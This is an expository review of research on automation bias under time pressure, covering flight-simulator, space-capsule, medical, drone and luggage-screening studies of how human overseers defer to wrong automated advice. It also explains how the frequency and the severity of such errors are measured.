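# Time pressure and deference to automated advice in human oversight of AI

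## Automation bias, time pressure, and how frequency differs from severity

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It is a concern wherever people have to catch a system's mistakes, which they often must do quickly. Time pressure could make them follow wrong advice more often, or it could make each mistake worse without making mistakes more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the second pattern in a small experiment. Pathologists under time pressure gave up correct judgements for wrong AI estimates no more often than they did without it, but those mistakes were larger.

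A physician who uses an AI scribe is in this position. The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note, which the physician reads, corrects and signs. *For the record*, a review, reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft, which would add up to 72 minutes in a day with sixteen patients. It also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A physician who is running late and skims the draft will probably lose some of that benefit, and it is hard to predict which errors they will miss.

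### What counts as a wrong deferral

The physician is an overseer, meaning a person who can accept, change or reject what an automated system advises or does. The scribe works as a decision aid, which gives advice but leaves the final decision to the person. Suppose a patient takes fifteen milligrams of a drug, but the draft lists fifty and the physician signs it. The physician has made a commission error, which means following automated advice that is wrong. If the patient mentions chest pain, the draft leaves it out and the physician doesn't notice, the physician has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *For the record* suggests that omissions may be especially hard to catch, since the reader has to recognise that something is absent.

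Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the system, whether the system is right or wrong. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much, which seems true of many people working to a deadline. High reliance isn't a fault in itself. If an aid is right 95% of the time and the overseer 80% of the time, it is sensible to follow the aid nearly always. We can therefore learn little from a rise in reliance under time pressure until we look at the cases where the aid is wrong.

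The narrower measure counts wrong deferrals, in which a person gives up a correct judgement for wrong automated advice. Medical studies call these accepted negative consultations. Each case in which the person's own judgement was right and the advice was wrong is an opportunity for a wrong deferral. Cases where the person and the system already agree are not counted. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the system or simply thought the same.

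Not all studies count over-reliance this way. Raees and Papangelis list the eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. Only two include an opportunity for over-reliance, where a person who was right gets wrong advice and either keeps the right answer or abandons it. An older scoring method counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person was wrong before seeing any advice. About ten of the 22 studies in their review use this older method, under which the over-reliance rate can rise just because hurried people do worse on their own.

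Counting opportunities also requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Most of the reviewed studies get this record by asking for an answer, showing the advice, and asking again. The physician with the scribe never writes a first version, so nobody could count the opportunities from the signed notes.

Frequency is how often wrong deferrals happen, and it depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose the system's output is wrong in 50 of 1,000 reviews. Unhurried overseers would judge 40 of those 50 correctly on their own, but they defer to the system in 8 of the 40. That is 0.8% of all decisions and 20% of opportunities, meaning cases where the system is wrong and the overseer would have been right alone. Under time pressure, they would judge only 32 correctly on their own, and they again defer in 8. The rate per decision is still 0.8%, but the rate per opportunity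 rises to 25%. A finding of no increase in wrong deferrals can therefore hide the fact that people have become easier to mislead.

### The arithmetic of harm

Severity is how much harm or error follows from a wrong deferral once it has happened. It enters the total as a separate factor:

Expected harm per decision = P(advice wrong) × P(person defers, given wrong advice) × average loss per deferral

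Keep the 1,000 reviews and the 50 wrong outputs, and suppose that overseers accept 60% of the wrong ones at a loss of 1,000 dollars each. They accept 30, and the harm is 30,000, or 30 per review. If acceptance rises to 72%, they accept 36 and the harm is 36,000. If acceptance stays at 60% and the average loss rises to 1,200, the harm is also 36,000. (If both happen, it is 43,200.)

The two routes to 36,000 call for different remedies. When people accept too many wrong outputs, the natural fixes aim to reduce that number, for instance by asking overseers to commit to an answer before they see the advice. When the number is steady but the losses have grown, it makes more sense to add checks to the expensive cases. An organisation could send anything above a certain sum to a second reader, or stop a decision when the final figure is far from the first one. It would also need to track the size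 of the losses, because a dashboard that shows only the number of wrong approvals would not reveal the problem.

The formula's middle term covers every wrong output that the person accepts, even when they would have made the wrong judgement alone and the advice may not have caused the loss. To isolate wrong deferrals, one can replace this term with the chance that the person's own judgement was right multiplied by the chance that they then gave it up. The formula also leaves out losses from rejecting good advice, which matter if the remedy makes overseers suspicious of all advice.

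### Deferring by degrees

How much severity can change depends on the form of the answer. In a yes-or-no decision, the case determines how much an error costs. Approving a fraudulent invoice for 3,500 loses 3,500 whether or not the clerk is hurried, so time pressure can change the average loss per error only by changing which errors get through. Suppose 25 of the 30 accepted errors cost 500 each and the other 5 cost 3,500 each, for a total of 30,000. If hurried clerks instead accept 23 of the 500 errors and 7 of the 3,500 errors, the number of errors is still 30, but the total loss rises to 36,000.

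A numerical estimate is different because a person can defer partly. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

Weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an overseer estimates that a repair will take 40 hours, the system estimates 80, and the overseer settles on 60. The weight given to the advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. If the repair takes 40 hours, the final estimate is off by 20 hours. Under time pressure, the same overseer settles on 70, which raises the weight to 0.75 and the error to 30 hours. A study that counts any final estimate more than ten hours off as a wrong deferral would record one in either case, even though the error is 50% larger under time pressure.

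Much of the existing research could not have detected this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers often measure how many people switch their answer when labels are discrete, and reserve weight of advice for continuous scales. Rosbach and colleagues note that most medical studies of automation bias use discrete decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug. In those studies, a change in severity could show up only in the mix of errors, and only if someone recorded how severe each error was. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* shows that this can be done. In this pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes, evaluated 356 of the drafts, and scored the errors they found from 0 to 5 for the harm each could do if uncorrected.

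A high weight of advice does not prove bias, because it measures how far people move toward advice, not whether the advice warranted that much movement. Rosbach and colleagues put the generally rational weight at 0.5 for well-meant advice that is independent of the first estimate, and they cite research in which people move only about 0.3 of the way on average. General practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk averaged about 0.54. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert in a forecasting experiment.

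The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and it can become very large when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 50, advice of 51 and a final answer of 54 give a weight of 4. Researchers often clip the values to lie between 0 and 1, and the forecasting experiment also dropped gaps below five units, but clipped values don't show who overshot the advice or moved away from it. One alternative divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always stays between 0 and 1 but doesn't show direction. In the repair example, it gives 0.75 both to the person who moves from 40 to 70 and to someone who goes past the advice to 100, whose error is twice as large.

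### Viewing limits, deadlines and workloads

Time pressure means having less time than the person would choose to take, and it can take several forms. A viewing limit removes the evidence after a fixed period, though the person may keep thinking about it. A response deadline requires an answer by a certain time. A heavy workload sets no time limit on any single case but gives the person more cases than they can comfortably finish, which is the physician's situation.

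Viewing limits, deadlines and workloads put overseers in quite different positions. Once a viewing limit has passed, even a very careful person cannot go back and check, and if the advice stays on the screen it may be the only thing left to consult. With a deadline, the person still chooses what to look at first. With a workload, the person can also use time saved on one case for another. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants had five minutes for 30 distorted images, an average of ten seconds each, and could either follow the AI's label or classify each image themselves. Following the label was quicker, and the time saved could go to later images. People can divide their time fairly well. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reports that when experimenters set one limit for a whole set of tasks, participants spent more time on the harder ones.

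*When time is money* studies time pressure that comes from the cost of delay rather than a fixed deadline. It finds that people generally adapted to this pressure, but that participants who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort. Although the task did not involve automated advice, the result is a reason to doubt that telling a rushed reviewer to be more careful will be enough.

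A time limit also may not create pressure. Pressure depends on the time available compared with the time required, as *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, compares models that use the ratio of the two, the difference, or the relative difference. In the nursing study *Do nurses reason ‘adaptively’ in time limited situations*, a 20-second limit had little effect on the quality of judgements in simulated acute care, but 20 seconds was enough for the task, though not generous. So when an experiment finds no effect of time pressure, the first thing to check is whether the participants were short of time.

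### How people adapt, and what that means for reliance

Rosbach and colleagues call earlier findings on how time pressure affects reliance on automated advice mixed. General research on decisions under time pressure gives some reason to expect this, since people have several ways to cope. *Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless assumes that a shorter time limit raises reliance on AI tools, and tests its new measure on that basis by comparing people who had one hour for a coding task with people who had four.

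Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, observed three responses to time pressure. Sixteen students chose among sets of four gambles on a computer that hid each payoff and probability behind a box. They had to move the mouse into a box to read it, so the computer could record what they looked at and for how long. On half the problems they had 15 seconds. They then worked faster, spending 0.49 seconds per box instead of 0.67. They also looked at less, opening about 17 boxes instead of 35, and gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome. Finally, they shifted towards a simpler strategy, comparing the gambles one outcome at a time more often and evaluating each gamble as a whole less often, though the evidence for this shift was weaker. Their choices got worse at first but mostly recovered with practice.

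With a 25-second limit, ten other students mainly sped up. They showed weak signs of focusing on the most important information and no signs of changing strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then focus on the most important information, and change strategy only when neither is enough. This suggestion rests on a comparison between two small groups, and there is a competing account. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, describe earlier work in which people tended either to speed up or to filter information, but not both, as if each person had a preferred method. They also report that some people ignore the deadline and others fall back on habit.

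None of those gambles came with advice, so we can only infer what they imply for reliance. Reliance should change least if time pressure simply makes overseers work faster. They would still look at both the evidence and the advice, only more briefly, and should follow the advice about as often, with a few more slips. But they may seem faster because they are settling for less evidence. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded* describes answering as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold, and a time limit may lower the threshold and cut into checking. If wrong advice has already brought an overseer close to an answer, a lower threshold means stopping before the check that would have exposed the mistake, so wrong deferrals per opportunity would go up.

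Considering less information could increase or decrease reliance on advice, depending on what people drop. In *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, the most probable model of participants' decisions used four features without time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure, dropping the less informative features first. An overseer who considers the advice the most informative item will keep it and drop the raw evidence, and so follow both right and wrong advice more often, while one who considers it just another thing to read will drop it. Time pressure could also increase severity when the answer is a number, because someone who has seen less of the evidence has less confidence in their own estimate and more reason to move a long way towards the system's.

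Time pressure should change reliance most when it leads people to switch strategies. The simplest strategy is to accept whatever the system advises, which raises the acceptance of wrong advice to 100% and the weight of advice to 1. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) had mixed findings overall, but it found that people under time pressure over-relied more and answered faster when the AI's advice came first than with other forms of assistance. A milder version of accepting all advice may explain that result. Answering from habit without consulting the system is also simple, but it lowers reliance.

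An overseer with many cases to review can also follow the advice where an error would do little harm and save the time for cases where it would do more. If the clerks did this with their invoices, they might accept 35 of the errors that cost 500 and only 1 of those that cost 3,500. Wrong approvals would rise from 30 to 36, but the harm would fall from 30,000 to 21,000.

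## The flight-simulator experiments and the 2010 review of automation bias

The students who chose among gambles received no advice. Research on people who receive automated advice began largely in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the navigation, fuel planning and fault detection. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began to test whether aids meant to reduce human error also cause new errors. Their experiments kept participants busy but never varied the time available.

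### An aid that is usually right

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the work, eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which needed constant attention. They also had to press one button when a gauge entered its red zone and another when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events, one every 40 seconds on average. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond.

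Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the monitor could fail, whereas the gauges and the map were always right. The monitor then failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others.

On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

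The 65% is the rate at which students accepted wrong advice. It is not strictly the rate of wrong deferrals per opportunity, because nobody recorded what the students thought before each instruction appeared. The two rates are probably close, though, since the scores imply that the unaided students handled nearly all of those six events correctly.

The monitor still helped on balance, if every event matters equally. Of the 88 events where it worked, aided students responded correctly to 83.0 and unaided students to 71.9. Of the 12 where it failed, aided students got 5.6 right and unaided students about 11.8. (The comparison is a little rough, because any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event.) The monitor thus added about eleven correct responses and lost about six. If each mistake on the 12 failures had been twice as harmful as other mistakes, the monitor would have done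 slightly more harm than good. The experiment measured only how often people erred, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to a real cockpit.

The experiment doesn't show the effect of time pressure either, because both groups had the same schedule and the same ten seconds for a gauge. The aided students did not find the task easier, and their tracking was not significantly better, so the aid seems to have freed little attention for tracking.

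### Accountability, training and a second crew member

People who stop checking because a machine is monitoring for them might check more if they had to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using the same kind of flight task. They told different groups of students that they would have to account for different parts of their performance. Students who were accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

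Accountability in this experiment seems to have directed people's attention to whatever they had to justify. That is a reason to doubt that a target for cases per hour will make reviewers more careful, even if managers enforce it strictly. But the result is not evidence that a shorter deadline increases errors, because students who had to justify slow responses had the same amount of time as everyone else.

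The effect was also less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of modern airliners in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more, but the researchers found this link only in a post hoc analysis, and it may exist because conscientious pilots tend both to feel responsible and to check the automation.

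Skitka's report to NASA also covers an experiment with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the monitor's instructions, some were told that they had to, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither the second crew member nor the prompt made a difference. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told that they had to verify and 3.84 for those told only that they could. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

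The explanation helped, but people who had just heard about automation bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The failure of the second crew member is less surprising given that the co-pilots had to work through 75 multiplication problems while they were supposed to be monitoring, so both people in each pair were distracted.

### Complacency and bias as one problem of attention

By 2010, two bodies of research dealt with people's failure to catch a machine's mistakes. One was about complacency, in which people detect malfunctions less well when a system is automated than when they run it by hand, and the other was about automation bias in the use of decision aids. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention explains much of both.

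They first argue that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Someone whose only job is to watch the automation has no other task to attend to. In the flight task, however, the joystick target can drift away while the person checks a gauge, and the gauge is usually fine.

This account easily explains omission errors. A person who expects the aid to announce events stops scanning the gauges, and then misses an event that the aid doesn't announce. Many commission errors also involve a failure of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey point out that many people who follow wrong advice have never looked at the conflicting information, or have looked without taking it in. Commission errors had seemed more like errors of judgement, in which a person sees the conflicting information but gives the machine too much weight.

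The 2010 review then adds a feedback loop. Because the aid is usually right, someone who skips a check usually gets away with it and becomes more likely to skip the next one. The review calls this effect learned carelessness. A visible failure lowers trust, which recovers slowly. The strength of the effect depends on the person, the workload and the system. People watch a system much more closely, for instance, when its reliability varies over time than when it stays constant.

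Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts are susceptible as well as novices. In one experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In another, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. Far fewer of them spotted a conflict when the device failed than when they worked without it. The review also concludes that practice does not remove complacency, that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's training did, however, reduce commission errors.

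The condition Parasuraman and Manzey name in the review's conclusions is multiple-task load, not time pressure. Multiple-task load is close to a heavy workload, which is one form of time pressure, but much less like a viewing limit or a deadline on a single decision. It follows from their model that if a deadline makes attention scarcer, people should check less and follow wrong advice more often. But someone with five seconds and a single task has nothing else competing for that time. Manzey later tested time pressure directly.

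The review does not settle how severe the errors are either, since its evidence is mainly detection rates and error counts. In one of its examples, every pilot in an experiment who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, yet the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. Shutting down a healthy engine is the more drastic mistake, but each would count as one commission error.

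### Following wrong advice after checking it

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether inattention alone explains automation bias. If it did, getting people to look at the evidence would be enough to prevent the bias. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, and recorded what the students looked at. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause and send the right repair order. They could click on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see each one for ten seconds. They also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

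Fourteen students worked without help, and the other 42 each had one of three aids. The simplest only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended what to do, and the most automated carried out the repair once the student confirmed its plan. The researchers told these students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and got the nineteenth wrong.

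Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The differences between the three aids were small and not significant.

Of the 18 people who were misled, only seven had failed to open all the readings they needed. The other eleven had opened every one and still followed the wrong diagnosis. People who caught the mistake spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Many of the eleven may therefore never have noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis. After a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues separated three possible causes of commission errors: incomplete checking, discounting information that contradicts the aid, and looking at such information without taking it in.

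Earlier experiments with the same simulation had pointed more strongly to incomplete checking. Between 21% and 75% of participants in those experiments followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not verified it properly. The 2012 result doesn't overturn this, since it comes from one fault and 18 people. It does show that an organisation can't rely on logs of which documents a reviewer opened, because a hurried reviewer could open all of them, absorb very little, and leave the same log as a careful one.

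Manzey and colleagues also found that people checked less thoroughly when checking was harder. Students with an aid completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The drop was largest with the most automated aid, whose users tended to skip the extra interventions needed to tell two diagnoses apart. A more recent study, *Bias in the Loop*, similarly found that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type in the right value after flagging an AI's error.

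None of these studies varied the time limit. An older experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, comes closest to testing its effect. One version of the aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed its plan within a fixed time. People with this aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only made recommendations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if deadlines simply made people defer. However, the two versions differed in more than the deadline, and participants improved a lot with practice, so Manzey and colleagues treat the result as hard to interpret.

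### What the medical reviews counted

Medical studies give a better idea of how often people abandon a correct judgement, because several of them asked clinicians for an answer both before and after they consulted a system. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of research from several fields with a focus on healthcare, reported that clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 6 to 11% of consultations. That figure covers all consultations, so the rate must be higher among those where the clinician was right at first and the system gave wrong advice.

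The 6 to 11% figure often appears beside another estimate, that wrong advice raises the risk of error by 26%. Lyell and Coiera (2017) cite this estimate in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, and it comes from a pooled analysis by Goddard and colleagues. The increase is relative to how often clinicians err without the system, so if they would get 20% of cases wrong on their own, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. The two figures therefore measure different things. Goddard and colleagues set out to assess the severity of automation bias as well as its frequency, but both figures measure frequency.

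Goddard and colleagues are also a source for the common claim that time pressure makes automation bias worse. They list time constraint, workload and task complexity among the conditions that affect it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which draws on their review, states without qualification that all three make automation bias more likely. This is plausible, but the list doesn't show how large the effect of time pressure is, or whether it remains when workload is held constant.

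The other two conditions on the list have not held up consistently. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which wrong or missing computer alerts produced both commission and omission errors. Neither more complex prescribing tasks nor interruptions affected automation bias. Lyell and Coiera, who reviewed 40 studies, also dispute the importance of competing tasks. They found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. They attribute the bias to the mental effort the decision demands, which competing tasks are just one way to increase. If they are right, a short deadline should do the most damage when checking the advice takes many steps, and little when a glance is enough.

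### Whether relying on a good system is a bias

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection to this research. A person who checks a reliable system only occasionally will miss some failures, even if occasional checking is the best policy, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal monitor would check the system and then find that people check it less often.

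Suppose an aid is wrong in 2% of cases, and a one-minute check always exposes the mistake. An overseer who checks every case spends an average of 50 minutes for each mistake caught, so the checks are worthwhile only if preventing a mistake is worth more than 50 minutes of the overseer's time. If a deadline doubles the value of each minute, preventing a mistake must be worth twice as much to justify the checks. A sensible overseer will then check fewer cases and accept more wrong advice. Wrongly deferring more often under time pressure could therefore be reasonable.

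Skitka's own numbers give the objection some support. A student who obeyed every instruction and never looked at a gauge would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, more than the average of 83.7 for the unaided students, who had to find everything themselves. The aided students averaged 88.7.

But the students could have done better by treating each announcement as a cue to glance at the relevant gauge. There is some evidence that this would not have hurt their tracking much, since the unaided students watched all the instruments throughout and their tracking was not significantly worse. The aided students also underestimated the monitor's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two accounts of the bias, one based on mental shortcuts and the other on too much trust. The students' low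 estimates fit the first account better, at least if trust means a belief about accuracy.

Manzey and colleagues answer the objection more directly, because they did work out what an ideal monitor would look at. For each fault, they listed the readings needed to verify the diagnosis and measured what share of them participants opened. While the aid was working, participants opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and over time they dropped only the optional ones. This looks like a sensible way to save effort, and it partly vindicates them. The eleven who opened everything and were still misled are harder to defend, because they had already made most of the effort that a check requires without benefiting from it.

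The people who were misled kept to their usual pace, so I think most of them probably read the graph inattentively rather than deciding to trust the aid over their own reading. That decision could have been reasonable after 18 correct diagnoses, but someone making it would probably have paused over the contradiction between the aid and the graph. The experiment did not record what participants were thinking.

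The same dispute now extends to generative AI. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use it for documentation, respondents verified about 70% of its output on average. Those who trusted it more checked less completely, and those who had seen it make errors checked more. The survey could not distinguish complacency from experienced users concentrating on the passages most likely to be wrong. Data on how serious an error in each unchecked passage would have been could help to separate the two. A hurried clinician who prioritises the most important passages should make more errors but, on average, less serious ones. If the errors become more serious instead, sensible prioritising is a poor explanation, unless the clinician had no way to tell which passages mattered.

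## Target detection and luggage screening: opposite results from two research groups

Two research groups studied time pressure in visual search, in which a person looks for a target in a cluttered image while an automated aid indicates whether one is there. Starting in 2008, Stephen Rice, David Keller and their colleagues varied how long people had to decide, which the flight-simulator and space-capsule experiments had not done, and found that hurried people follow the aid more closely. Starting in 2020, Dietrich Manzey, who had led the space-capsule research, and Tobias Rieger ran similar experiments at the Technical University of Berlin. Their hurried participants often seemed to follow the aid no more closely than unhurried participants did.

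### Searching drone images in a hurry

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated diagnosis. They varied the time available and the reliability of the aid. Participants under time pressure were more likely to follow the aid than those who had longer. This extra reliance, which the paper calls dependence, improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance got worse when the aid was unreliable.

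The improvement is surprising, because less time normally makes people worse at visual search. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe how it arose in another of Rice and Keller's experiments. Participants with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and so did worse than the aid would have alone. Those under time pressure tended to go along with it and did as well as the aid or better. The group had already written about such gains in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008).

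The result for the unreliable aid is harder to interpret. People also perform worse under time pressure when they have no aid, so hurried participants may have done badly because they followed more wrong advice or because they saw less of each image. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how well the same people searched without the aid under the same time limit.

Rice's group also asked whether people keep following an aid once they are no longer rushed. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (2010), Rice, Keller and colleagues had 72 students search for targets in two sessions, with an aid that was right 95% of the time. The students worked under time pressure in both sessions, only the first, only the second, or neither. Those who started under time pressure did just as well in the second session whether or not they were still rushed,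 and they kept following the aid when they had time to overrule it.

These students seem to have learned from working under time pressure that the aid was usually right. The learned carelessness that Parasuraman and Manzey describe works in much the same way. Learning this was useful with a 95% reliable aid, but relying on it would be harmful if the aid later got worse or if the next images were of a kind it handled badly.

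Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the target was to find. Time pressure helped less when the target was easy to spot. This makes sense because someone who can see the target at a glance has little to gain from an aid, and following the aid closely means accepting its mistakes too.

### Re-planning a missile strike

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) tested the same idea on a longer task. Sixteen people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assigned missiles to missions. They had to meet fixed requirements, such as warhead type, and optimise other features, such as each missile's probability of hitting its target. They could make the assignments by hand or use an automatic function, which always met the fixed requirements but usually didn't find the best plan.

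Each person worked through two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to re-plan the strike. The odds of making more calls to the automation were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the plans did not change significantly, and neither did the frequency of three common sequences of actions, which together covered about 85% of what people did on the screen.

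The doubling is weak evidence about time pressure, because participants in the rushed scenario had a second plan to make. They might have called the automation again even with ten minutes left. Boussemart and colleagues found no difference in the number of calls during the first three and a half minutes, but this only rules out a difference in the scenarios' initial difficulty. A cleaner test would reverse the priorities in both scenarios and leave more time in one.

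In interviews afterwards, several participants said that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use it because they knew that its plans were not optimal. The participant with the best score under time pressure accepted the automatic plan as good enough and then changed the assignment of two missiles. Time pressure can evidently keep people from using an aid that they have to call up themselves, especially if they haven't practised with it.

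### Sensitivity and response criterion

The Berlin group measured performance with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Suppose a screener looks for knives in X-rays of luggage. Bags with knives look more suspicious on average, but some harmless bags also look suspicious and some knives are hard to see. The screener therefore has to decide how suspicious a bag must look before stopping it.

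That level is the response criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the impressions from knife bags and harmless bags lie on average. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate, which is the share of knife bags that the screener stops, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless bags that the screener stops:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

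The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives about 1 for 84%, 0 for 50% and −1 for 16%. A screener with a positive criterion needs a lot of evidence before stopping a bag, and one with a negative criterion stops bags readily.

| Screener | Knife bags stopped, of 100 | Harmless bags stopped, of 100 | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
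| Unhurried | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Hurried, and sees less | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hurried, and wants more evidence | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

When hurried, both screeners miss 31 knives instead of 16. The first has become worse at telling bags with knives from bags without, while the second can still tell them apart as well as before but has become reluctant to stop bags.

An aid also has a sensitivity and a criterion, and someone who always obeyed it would have the same scores. If time pressure makes people follow the aid more, their scores should move towards the aid's. Researchers can therefore look for extra reliance without asking people what they thought.

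### Advice before or after the search

Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray in a luggage-screening task. Some participants worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, people saw the aid's advice before inspecting the bag. Time pressure made performance worse, and the aid did not change this effect. In the second experiment, people inspected the bag, saw the advice and then made their final decision. Time pressure hurt performance only among those who worked alone.

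One possible reason is that people who see the advice first then test it by searching. If the aid warns of a knife and a hurried screener looks for it and finds nothing, the warning may seem wrong, although the screener has hardly looked. Someone who gets the advice after a hasty search knows how little they saw and may be more willing to accept it. The experiments did not test this explanation, and because the comparison is between two separate experiments, other differences between the participants could also have contributed.

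Other research gives some support to showing advice second. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* found more over-reliance among rushed people who saw the AI's advice first. The Berlin participants who saw advice first had a different problem, since they seem to have gained too little from it. Showing advice second also leaves a record of people's first answers, as in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025).

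### A closer look at hurried searching

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how people searched. Their 45 participants, all novices, saw each X-ray in full for a fifth of a second, then only the part inside a small window that they moved with the mouse. They had either five or ten seconds per bag. Half of the bags contained a gun or a knife.

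For half of the 240 bags, participants had an aid whose verdict appeared before the X-ray and stayed on the screen during the search. The aid was right 85% of the time. It missed only 2 of 60 weapons but wrongly flagged 16 of 60 harmless bags, because the researchers wanted it to produce more false alarms than misses, as real screening systems do.

The shorter limit created time pressure. With five seconds instead of ten, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% and sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96. The criterion rose from −0.24 to −0.05, meaning that hurried people were less ready to report a weapon.

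The aid's sensitivity was 2.59 and its criterion was −0.56. If people had followed the aid more when hurried, it should have protected their sensitivity and lowered their criterion towards its own. Neither happened to a significant degree. The shorter limit had much the same effect with the aid as without it, and Rieger and colleagues report no evidence of greater dependence under time pressure.

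Their accuracy figures add little to this conclusion. Hurried people were right about 84% of the time and the aid 85%, so they could have followed it much more often without noticeably changing their accuracy. The sensitivity and criterion scores are better evidence, but Rieger and colleagues counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon". Someone who saw a warning, kept searching and ran out of time was therefore scored as if they had rejected the warning. One hurried participant never pressed the key for a harmless bag and let the time run out instead.

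The search records show that people with five seconds uncovered the image faster, at 14.7% per second instead of 11.3%, but uncovered less of it in harmless bags before deciding. People can stop searching once they find a weapon, but they have to look through the whole bag to be sure it is harmless, so a time limit mostly affects decisions to let a bag pass. People who had the aid also stopped searching harmless bags earlier, but time pressure did not significantly strengthen this effect.

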